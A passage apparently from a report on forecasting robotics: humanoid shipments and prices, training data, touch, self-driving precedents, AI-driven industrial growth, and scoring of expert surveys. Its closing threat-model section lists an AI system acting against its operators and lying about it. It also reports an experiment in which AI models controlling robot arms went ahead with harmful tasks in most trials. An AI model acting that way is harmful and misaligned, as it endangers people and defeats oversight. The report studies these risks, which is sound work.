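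Repeated measurements of success on a fixed set of tasks would be the most useful trend data, but the public evidence consists mostly of one-time measurements. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 52% of the time on tasks from Holson's first list, and Holson then published a different list. If somebody repeats such a test, the failure rate is better to extrapolate than the success rate, which can't exceed 100%. If the 48% failure rate of December 2025 halved every year on the same tasks, it would reach 1% in mid-2031 and 0.1% in late 2034. If it halved every six months, it would reach those levels in autumn 2028 and mid-2030. Nobody knows which rate is right, or whether failures halve at regular intervals.

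Average prices may be a poor guide to whether humanoids are getting cheaper. The market research firm IDC found that the average fell from $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to $29,600 in the first half of 2026, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*. The newer figure matches total revenue ($740 million) divided by units (25,000). But CGTN (2026) reported IDC totals for all of 2025 of about $440 million and 18,000 robots, or $24,400 each. Subtracting the first half of 2025 leaves an average of roughly $20,000 for the second half. Unless IDC has revised its figures, the average fell by nearly half and then rose by nearly half within a year. The most likely cause is a changing mix of small and full-size robots. The price of one model, or of robots that can lift a given load, would be a better measure.

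Rodney Brooks doubts that prices can fall very far. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he argues that machines that carry real loads can't shrink as computer chips did. He allows that today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually permit a fourfold price cut. This argument leaves out mass production and profit margins. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a later study by the two Epoch AI researchers who graded robot tasks, reports that Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut Boston Dynamics by over 90%. That is more than a tenfold difference, although a $1,600 entry-level robot dog is not the same product as an industrial one.

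Shipments have the longest data series, but even recent totals are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a total almost a quarter below IDC's, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives one in between.

| Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | Growth in a year |
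|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 275% |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | nearly 300% |
| IDC, in Webtekno | about 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 432% |

The IDC figures are odd because the ten makers that Webtekno lists account for only about 17,000 of the 25,000 robots, yet the tenth, Figure, shipped only dozens. If these really were the ten largest, nearly eighty smaller companies would have had to supply the rest. Either the list leaves out some sizeable makers or the total is too high.

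The robots' uses matter more than their exact number. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. The last two shares come to about 4,000 robots. Counterpoint Research's earlier *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027, which now looks very optimistic. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's own body, counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* reports that carmakers that try humanoids usually have fewer than ten.

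Trends are steadier for older kinds of robot. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). IFR expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029 (CursDeGuvernare, *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*), which means growth of about 7% a year after 2026. IFR (2026) separately counts professional service robots, such as those that carry goods in warehouses, which grew by 24% to almost 250,000 units. Customers buy most of these machines for the work they do, so their growth is better evidence about useful robots than the humanoid boom is.

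### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a shortage of training data will hold robots back. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement, which the internet doesn't hold. The largest such dataset reported when he wrote contained about one year of data, collected in under a year by many people operating robots. At one year of data per year, collecting as much data for a robot as ChatGPT has would take 100,000 years.

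Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be that long. The division assumes a constant rate of collection, but collection is growing. If the amount collected each year doubles annually, the total will pass 100,000 years of data after about 17 years, in the early 2040s. Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If each recorded eight hours of useful work a day, the fleet would collect nearly 17,000 years of data annually and close the gap in six years. That estimate depends on the work being useful, since recordings of 50,000 robots dancing or moving the same box would teach a model very little about kitchens.

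The target is also uncertain, since nobody has shown that robots need as much data as language models. The best evidence would be a scaling curve, which relates success on unfamiliar tasks to the amount of training data. Physical Intelligence and the Toyota team showed that broad robot data helps, but each comparison gives only two points, too few to show how much data is enough or whether the benefit fades as data grows. Holson guesses that each step towards generality takes ten times as much data, which would put Goldberg's target five steps away.

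Simulation is a cheaper source of training data than people remotely controlling robots, and it works well for flying and walking. The racing drone Swift and the four-legged BP2 both learned in simulators. Simulation is much less reliable for manipulation, which depends on friction, slight bending and the exact points of contact. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it, and roboticists agree that building an accurate simulator for handling objects is a grand challenge.

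Human video is plentiful. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, a third of Goldberg's target. Figure plans to teach its humanoids from first-person video, and Tesla's workers wear five cameras while they fold T-shirts. Goldberg objects that software can't yet recover precise 3D finger movements from 2D video. Tesla's cameras may reduce that problem, since they film the same hands from several angles. A fair test would be to train one robot with the video and one without, then compare their success on the same unfamiliar tasks.

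Goldberg favours robots that do paid work while they collect data. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has sorted over 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of robot data. That is about 520 packages per robot-hour, of which the robots drop a few, so they succeed more than 99% of the time. They combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move. Others put more faith in learning. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data-driven methods in a debate that Goldberg moderated, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Goldberg agrees that learning will eventually prevail, so they disagree mostly about when.

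### Hands without touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that the companies are collecting the wrong data. If he is right, collecting more of it won't help. He draws on the three great successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each, engineers first put the raw signal into a form suited to learning. Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split these into frequency bands. Image systems preserve which points lie next to each other and recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. Language models break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.

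Engineers could do this because people had spent decades, or millennia in the case of writing, finding ways to store and transmit sound, pictures and language. Nobody has done the same for touch, which human dexterity depends on heavily. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

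Teleoperation doesn't fill the gap either. Brooks quotes Holson, who observes that the operator usually feels no force at the wrist, gets no sense of touch from the robot, and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses from videos that the precision is one to three centimetres, which is enough for handling towels. A robot that learns from such demonstrations will probably have the same limits.

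In the match experiment, though, touch made the woman much faster but wasn't indispensable. She still lit the match with numb fingertips and no mention of practice, although she could feel the rest of her hand. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. A hook has no touch sensors, though its wearer can feel some resistance through the cable and harness. Physical Intelligence's robots did most of Holson's first tasks with cameras and pincers.

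These replies refute the claim that useful handling requires a humanlike sense of touch, but they don't show that video alone will produce human dexterity. Brooks mainly disputes that second claim, and Figure and Tesla need it to be true if their robots are to do any job a person can. Denain and Rivière expect early demand to come from warehouses and light manufacturing, which don't require full dexterity. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. His conclusion could also become outdated as researchers collect touch data. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group has attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that they can record a person's movements and the robot hand's touch readings together.

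### Self-driving cars as a precedent

An assessor can also ignore the mechanisms and ask how long a similar technology took. Self-driving cars are the usual comparison, but the time they took depends on which milestone counts as the end. Waymo, then a project inside Google, was testing on roads in 2009. It began charging passengers near Phoenix nine years later, in December 2018, at first with a safety driver in the car. It opened rides without a safety driver to the public there in October 2020, eleven years after the 2009 tests. Holson had to wait until 2024 for such a ride, fifteen years after those tests.

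Forecasters have just as much choice about where to start counting. Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT by 1961, and counting from then, the wait for a general household robot has already lasted 65 years. Counting nine to fifteen years from Physical Intelligence's results of December 2025 gives a date between late 2034 and late 2040, mostly beyond the near term. Brooks used his own rule to predict that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity would arrive more than ten years after September 2025.

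Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorting machines both work in limited settings, collect data as they go and call on remote staff when something unfamiliar happens. But a robot hand has to touch things, while a car mostly has to avoid touching them, and simulators are weakest at modeling contact. Data was also easier to collect for cars at first, because a person could drive one normally while its sensors recorded.

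However, robots' mistakes often do much less harm than a self-driving car's. Ambi's customers put up with a few dropped packages an hour, but no city would accept a taxi that hit something that often. Waymo's history is therefore a better guide to home robots that work near children than to machines behind a fence. Robots already pick items in warehouses for paying customers, so Waymo's fifteen-year wait does not apply to that work. Today's robot developers also start with learning methods that Waymo lacked in 2009.

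### AI that speeds up robotics

All these projections assume that people go on doing the research and building the factories. Researchers at Forethought, an institute in Oxford that studies the effects of AI, have explored what would happen if AI took over both. They call the result an industrial explosion, and the argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems take over AI research, and their progress feeds on itself. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the crux this way: if research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same, do algorithms at least double in quality? If so, each doubling of digital researchers makes the next possible. Estimates from past research leave room for either answer, with a good chance that it is yes.
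2. The resulting AI can control robots about as well as people could.
3. Those robots can do the work that limits production, including building factories and making parts for more robots.
4. Their owners reinvest much of the output instead of consuming it.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without human workers, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They discuss a case for output doubling every week and how natural resources might limit growth. Nobody has built machines that work with atomic precision, so weekly doubling has little bearing on the next ten years.

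Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more cautious calculation using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He uses John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs. Binder applies it to an economy in which robots replace workers, so labour becomes something factories can make.

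| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Automated economy, everything reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, including time for construction | well under 2 years |
| The same, without fossil fuels | nearer 2 years than 1 |
| Automated economy, half reinvested | 20 months |
| Humanoid production, 2022–2025 trend | 6 months |
| Production of four-legged robots, 2022–2025 trend | 10 months |

The last two rows, from Denain and Rivière, measure the growth of a young industry rather than a whole economy. A young industry can double every six months by taking parts, workers and electricity from the rest of the economy, whereas the whole economy that Binder models has to double its steelworks and power stations too. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

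His calculation assumes artificial general intelligence, and he says current systems are not close to it. Its most important premise is that an AI capable of every remote job could also operate a robot. He supports this by citing remote manipulators, which people have used to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and to perform surgery. These are good evidence that machines can do skilled work under competent control, but they are specialised and expensive. He also estimates that a $30,000 robot working round the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. At the speeds Physical Intelligence reported, 4 to 10 times slower than a person, it would take 24 to 60 weeks, even with no failures or repairs.

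Physical testing would slow progress even if AI sped up design. An AI might design a new knee joint in an hour, but running the joint for 5,000 hours takes 208 days. Some tests can run in parallel. A hundred robots can finish 3,000 picking trials in 20 minutes, while one robot would need 33 hours. A more capable AI might also learn more from each trial. But wear takes time, and engineers can only partly speed it up by testing under harsher conditions. Binder avoids the need for new inventions by assuming 2017 production methods, but somebody would still have to get the first generation of robots working reliably.

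Supply chains are a more measurable limit. Denain and Rivière found that most parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful, but reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint, are not. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a typical humanoid needs six, so current output would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and fewer if their hands had many motors. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

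Building factories also takes time, about 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant. Wartime production offers some guide to how much governments and companies can speed up. In the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes two of their six main examples: American synthetic rubber, at more than 4, and small drones for the war in Ukraine, at about 1.2.

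Denain and Rivière conclude that if robots became useful enough to set off such demand at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder's model gives tens of millions of robots of all kinds within a few years. One likely reason for the difference is that his transition model has only 71 sectors, too few to show a shortage of one type of gear. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, which could make their figures too low.

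### Two paths from 50,000 humanoids

Current shipments give these arguments a common starting point. If companies ship N₀ robots this year and shipments double every T years, then after t years they ship:

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Take Counterpoint Research's forecast of 50,000 humanoids for 2026, and compare the six-month doubling time of recent years with one of twelve months.

| Year | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
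|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 2028 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 2029 | 3.2 million | 400,000 |
| 2030 | 12.8 million | 800,000 |
| 2036 | 52 billion | 51 million |

The faster path would mean about six new humanoids for every person on Earth in 2036, so growth has to slow at some point. In 2029, it would reach the limit of the expected supply of reducers. Denain and Rivière call the recent growth rate anomalous because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. The slower path stays well within the supply of reducers until 2030 and is close to IDC's forecast for that year. But that forecast is unstable. It has risen to 750,000 from the 510,000 given in April in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

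The starting number matters much less. Companies had shipped over 38,000 humanoids by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), so 50,000 for the year is probably slightly low. Bank of America's estimate of 90,000 looks too high, but starting from it would bring every later figure forward by only five months on the fast path and ten on the slow one. The two paths differ by a factor of two as early as 2027. Market researchers disagree by less than that, so even their imperfect counts should show which path is closer.

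## Asking experts for forecasts and scoring them

An assessor who needs a date for a particular achievement, such as the first robot to fold clothes as fast as a shop assistant, usually has to ask people, because trends in shipments and training data don't give one. Researchers call a structured way of doing this an elicitation. They choose a panel, word a milestone, ask for years or probabilities, fit a curve to each person's answers, combine the curves, and score the result once they know the outcome.

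AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Two of the surveys' robot milestones, folding laundry and a two-legged robot outrunning the fastest people over 5 kilometres, make good test cases. The early forecasts for both are now old enough to score, although the laundry forecasts are hard to score even with hindsight.

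### Choosing the panel

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 to take a survey. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group invited a random half of the people who had published at the same conferences in 2021. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues added four more conferences and journals in 2023 and offered people $50 to take part.

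| Survey | Invitations | Responses | Answers on each robot milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | Laundry 30, race 28 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | about 90 at most |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | about 250 |

The last column matters most here because, to keep the survey short, the researchers gave each person only four tasks, chosen at random from 32 (39 in 2023). The 2022 figure assumes that everyone again answered four. The 2016 race forecast therefore comes from 28 of the 352 respondents. About half gave years and the others gave probabilities, so each version of the question had only about 14 answers.

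People who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared samples of the two groups in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This could matter more for forecasts about robots than about mathematics, since companies build most of the record-breaking robots. None of the six conferences and journals specialises in robotics, though the panels did include some roboticists. AI Impacts thanks Karol Hausman, the Physical Intelligence co-founder, for taking part in 2022, but he may not have been assigned a robot question.

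### Wording the milestone

The laundry milestone is to "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." The race milestone is for an AI controlling a two-legged robot to "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets." Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, which the survey defines as when one of the best-funded laboratories "could implement it in less than a year", whether or not it would choose to.

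Respondents who are asked about feasibility don't have to guess what companies will want to do. But their forecasts are harder to score, because nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done, and a milestone may become feasible without anyone noticing.

Anyone who scores a forecast should check its original wording. Scott Alexander's 2023 blog post *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the surveys and summarised the laundry milestone as folding "as well as the best humans". The original standard is an average shop worker, which is easier to meet. The summary also leaves out speed, which is the hardest part for robots.

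The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In 2023 the panel gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every *occupation* instead, it put the 50% date at 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't, but one possibility they suggest is that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. If so, some of the 69-year gap reflects AI researchers' views about robots.

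For the same reason, surveys with different wording are hard to combine. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the two original conferences. Many of the questions were reworded, so AI Impacts considers much of the data not directly comparable with its own.

A better laundry milestone would include the test, as in "By the end of 2028, a robot folds 100 garments that it has not trained on, without human help, at least as fast as a shop employee folding the same pile, and independent judges accept at least 95 of them." This version is less general, but people who disagree about robots could agree on whether it had happened.

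### Asking for years or for probabilities

There are two ways to ask about timing. The researchers can name a probability and ask for the year, or name a year and ask for the probability. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of its respondents to each method. The median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) were:

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
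|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2, 5.5 and 10 years | 55%, 95% and 99% |
| 5 km race | 5, 10 and 20 years | 30%, 70% and 95% |

The two halves of each row differ when they should agree. People who answered in years put the chance of robots folding laundry within ten years at 90%, while people who answered in probabilities put it at 55%. For the race, the corresponding figures were 50% and 30%.

So few people answered that chance could explain either difference taken alone, but the same pattern has appeared in all three surveys. In 2023, people who gave years expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while the answers of people who gave probabilities implied 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an example from the question about retail salespeople. The typical person who gave a probability for 2043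 said 50%, but only about 15% of those who gave years put the 50% point later than 2043.

Nobody has established the cause. One possible cause is that people asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years from now infer from those dates that 50 years is a reasonable wait. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which method is more accurate, so they averaged the two. Researchers could instead ask each person both ways and show them any contradiction, though that would take more of their time.

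### From many answers to one date

Each person gives only three points, so the researchers fit a curve through them to estimate that person's probability for every other year. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Suppose one person gave the median answers for laundry: a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 5.5 and 90% within 10. One gamma curve that comes close is:

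F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2) (1 + t/2 + t²/8)

Here F is the probability that the task is feasible within t years. The curve gives 8% at 2 years, 52% at 5.5 years and 88% at 10 years. It can't pass through all three points exactly, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers.

This error is harmless, but others are not. Adamczewski found that one person had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to that person's answers gave 99.98%. That cuts the chance of it not happening by then from one in ten to one in 5,000. When he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones, though, the combined forecast hardly changed.

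The method of combining forecasts has a larger effect. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. If three people give 2%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 34%, while the median is 10%. Unlike the median, the mean depends on how confident the minority is. Adamczewski prefers the median but says he has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

The forecasts for the race show how much these choices matter. In 2016, 28 people answered the question. Those who gave years put the 50% point at ten years, or mid-2026. The answers of those who gave probabilities imply about 15 years, or 2031. The combined curves give 11.8 years, or spring 2028.

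### Scoring the race

In April 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record. Most of the survey's conditions are easy to check. The robot had two legs, ran on roads, and covered about four times the required 5 kilometres. At its average speed, it would run 5 kilometres in 11 minutes and 57 seconds, while the best human time on the road is a little under 13 minutes.

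It is reasonable to count the condition as met by April 2026 at the latest. The robot beat the record rather than the record holders in person, but the milestone requires only that a laboratory could win such a race. Brooks wanted to know how much help the robots had from support staff and vehicles, but this is not a serious objection for a 5-kilometre race, which leaves a robot much less time to overheat or run out of battery.

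| Forecast for the race | Date of 50% chance | Error against April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, people who gave years | June 2026 | 2 months too late |
| 2016, all answers combined | Spring 2028 | 2 years too late |
| 2016, people who gave probabilities | 2031 | 5 years too late |
| 2022, median in Alexander's table | 2032 | 6 years too late |

The 2023 panel predicted that both robot milestones would be reached within ten years, before late 2033. Among people who gave years, the average predicted wait for the race was about 3.5 years shorter than in 2022, while the wait for laundry barely changed.

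All the errors in the table are slightly too small, because the race was feasible before a robot ran it. In August 2025 the fastest humanoid at the Beijing Games covered 100 metres at 4.7 metres per second, which is too slow to keep up with a good human runner over 5 kilometres. Eight months later, a team managed the half-marathon. If that team counts as one of the best-resourced laboratories, the milestone was already feasible in August 2025 under the survey's definition, and every error should be at least eight months larger.

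### Scoring the laundry

The 2016 panel's combined forecast for laundry was 5.6 years, or early 2022. No robot had met the standard by then, and the public evidence suggests none has since. Physical Intelligence's robots failed on a quarter of harder items such as jeans, and DYNA Robotics claimed only 60% of a person's speed, on napkins. The median shop employee can fold jeans and works faster than that, so the robots fall short on both quality and speed.

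If the milestone is still unmet in October 2026, the forecast was more than four and a half years too early. The 2022 panel's median of 2027 could still be right.

This verdict is less certain than the one on the race, because a rich laboratory could perhaps reach the standard within a year if it worked on nothing else. But several well-funded companies have good commercial reasons to try, so the lack of a public success is fairly good evidence that the standard is still too hard to reach.

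A date can only be early or late. A probability can be scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 answers include a probability for ten years ahead, which was mid-2026:

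| Milestone and outcome by mid-2026 | People who gave years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Race: met | 50%, score 0.25 | 30%, score 0.49 |
| Laundry: not met | 90%, score 0.81 | 55%, score 0.30 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Both groups did worse than someone who gave every milestone a 50% chance. The people who gave probabilities did better overall than those who gave years, but only if laundry folding is judged not to have been feasible by mid-2026. If it is judged feasible, the averages become 0.13 for those who gave years and 0.35 for those who gave probabilities, which reverses the ranking. Two milestones are far too few to show which way of asking is better, particularly when one of them is open to dispute.

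### Why the 2022 panel did worse on the race

The 2022 panel had six more years of evidence than the 2016 panel, but its forecasts for the race and other milestones were worse. Alexander scored all 32 tasks in 2023 and found that six had come earlier than the 2016 panel expected and six later, while nine had come earlier than the 2022 panel expected and none later. The 2022 panel had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, and a few had happened before the survey began.

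Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, such as five for something fairly hard, rather than forecasting a date, and that they would choose the same number in any year. The robot milestones fit this well. The median for the race was ten years away in both 2016 and 2022. Laundry was 5.5 years away in 2016 and five in 2022.

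It can be rational to keep forecasting the same wait. If a milestone depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year, a forecaster who expected it in ten years should still expect a ten-year wait after six years without it. But if progress accumulates, as it did with humanoid running, the expected wait should get shorter. An assessor who reads "ten years" in a survey should look up what a similar panel said five years earlier. If that panel also said ten years, the forecast probably reflects how hard experts think the milestone is more than when they expect it.

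Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so the two surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by surveying the same experts repeatedly.

### Holson and Brooks

Individual forecasters give reasons and can explain what changed their minds, information that a median doesn't include. When Benjie Holson published his first list of household tasks in September 2025, he thought home robots were at least 15 years away. A few months later he told Scientific American that he now thought they were "at least six" years away, which moved his earliest date from about 2040 to about 2032.

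He had expected a long wait before a robot could even demonstrate anything useful in a home, and Physical Intelligence's results removed that wait. Turning a demonstration into a reliable product would still take time. Waymo, his own example of that work, took 15 years, which would again point to about 2040. Six years is therefore best read as the shortest wait he finds plausible.

Holson's forecasts for the tasks are easier to score. He expected robots to complete some of the bronze tasks within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the following six months, and the hardest after a year to a year and a half. After about three and a half months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks according to Scientific American, or ten by the company's own stricter count. Holson was too pessimistic about these tasks, even though he is a roboticist and wrote the test.

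Rodney Brooks has the longer public record. He published a list of dated predictions on his blog on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every January since. Many entries give a "no earlier than" date, and some also give a date by which he expects the event. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. He also predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter, would appear no earlier than 2026 as a laboratory demonstration, 2030 as an expensive product and 2035 as an affordable one.

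Brooks's prediction about taxis is the easiest to check. He wrote that no driverless service in a major American city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they like before 2032, even in a restricted area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, seven and a half years before his earliest date. Most passengers would say that the prediction failed, since the cars have no one at the wheel, though one could argue that the service isn't fully driverless because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck.

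A "no earlier than" date also favours sceptics, because it is wrong only if the event happens sooner. A forecaster who names a distant enough year will nearly always be right. Brooks's prediction about hands is more informative because it can be wrong in either direction. Holson's "at least six" has the same weakness as the taxi prediction, and he hasn't defined a home robot precisely enough for anyone to score his prediction.

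### Forecasters with a track record

The website Metaculus asks a large crowd instead of a panel of specialists. Its users forecast thousands of questions, most of which are answered within about a year, and the site gives more weight to users who have been right before. Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo analyzed 1,373 yes-or-no questions from the site. The crowd was more accurate than Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Its advantage was about 30% smaller on the 56 questions about AI. AI may be harder to predict, or Metaculus may just have chosen harder questions about it.

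Its best-known robot forecast is part of a question about general AI. To count, a system must answer expert-level questions, pass a programming interview and build a model (Alexander describes it as a Lego set) from instructions. In July 2026 the site's question list showed October 2032 for this system and August 2028 for a weaker one that doesn't have to handle objects. The assembly requirement probably explains some of the four-year gap, but the harder question also sets higher standards for knowledge, so neither forecast directly gives a date for capable robot hands.

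### What machine learning expertise is worth on robots

In 2016 the AI researchers expected laundry first (5.6 years), then assembling any Lego set (8.4 years), and the race last (11.8 years), but the race came first. The Lego milestone is probably still unmet, given that Rivière and Denain placed flat-pack furniture assembly at an early research stage in February 2026. The researchers were therefore too optimistic about two manipulation tasks and slightly too pessimistic about a locomotion task.

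One possible reason is that the panel knew more about machine learning than about robots. In 2016 folding a shirt may have looked like a vision problem, and vision was improving quickly. Someone who had tried to make a robot fold a shirt would have been more likely to notice the lack of training data and the limits of robot hands. The race required strong motors, good cooling and companies willing to pay for both, and people who publish at machine learning conferences aren't necessarily good judges of those.

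This explanation fits the results, but three tasks are too few to confirm it. The panel also did poorly at ordering tasks unrelated to robots. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the 2022 panel's predicted order of milestones and the actual order. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill.

It is also unclear whether roboticists would have done better. They have erred in both directions, since Moravec expected household robots too early, by 2010, and Holson expected too little of Physical Intelligence. The contrast with the AI researchers also comes partly from different standards. Holson accepted a single success at a tenth of human speed, while the laundry milestone requires the speed and quality of a person who folds clothes for a living. A forecaster can easily predict too late a date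 for the easier kind of milestone and too early a date for the harder kind.

In the 2023 survey, people who had published at the two original conferences and people who hadn't differed by about a month or less in their forecasts for both the race and the laundry. That suggests that a researcher's field within AI makes little difference, but the comparison doesn't separate out the people who build robots. AI Impacts also asks some respondents which research area they have worked in longest, and it publishes anonymised answers, so somebody could compare the roboticists with the rest. But if 5% of the panel worked on robots, only about a dozen of them would have answered each robot question in 2023, so a separate survey at robotics conferences would be more useful.

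## Turning a capability into an estimate of threat

A forecast that robots will fold laundry by 2030 doesn't tell an assessor how many people they might hurt. That requires a threat model, a stated chain from an actor and a capability to a particular harm. Building one takes six steps:

1. Name the actor. A careless owner, a stalker and a foreign intelligence service have different aims and very different resources.
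2. Name the robot. A vacuum cleaner, a delivery drone and a humanoid can't do the same damage.
3. Describe the route to control. An owner already has it. An outsider has to break in, corrupt a software update or get help from someone at the manufacturer.
4. State the harm in a form that someone could count, such as deaths, broken bones or days without a working port.
5. Estimate how many robots the actor could reach at once.
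6. List the defences and how often each one fails.

Someone who warns that hackers could turn humanoids against their owners has named the actor, the robot and, roughly, the harm. Without the last two steps, nobody can tell whether the warning is about a single frightening incident or a national emergency.

An estimate of threat starts with the actor because the right response depends on who is attacking. In the robot insurgency exercise, Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted incompatible responses to the same attack depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Defences also depend on the actor. For example, encrypted updates keep out outsiders but don't protect against a malicious manufacturer, which writes the updates itself.

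### Four causes of harm

A robot can injure someone in the same way for four quite different reasons:

| Cause | Example | Defences that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A humanoid loses its balance and falls on someone | Barriers, force limits, testing |
| Misuse by the owner | An owner orders a robot to hurt a visitor | Refusal by the robot's AI model, limits on strength, criminal law |
| Takeover by an outsider | A hacker steers a robot in someone else's home | Cybersecurity, an off switch on the body |
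| Action by an AI system against its operators' wishes | A robot enters a forbidden room and gives a false account of it | Training, monitoring, a shutdown that the AI can't override |

Two experiments from late 2026 show how hard these causes can be to separate. In September the company Robocurve gave three AI models control of a pair of robot arms and asked them to perform five dangerous acts, including stabbing a baby doll and putting a screwdriver into a toaster (Tom's Hardware, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*). Robocurve made the requests plainly, whereas researchers in 2024 had needed to trick models into such behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab the doll, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never refused that task on safety grounds. On the other four tasks, the two models went ahead in 158 of 160 trials.

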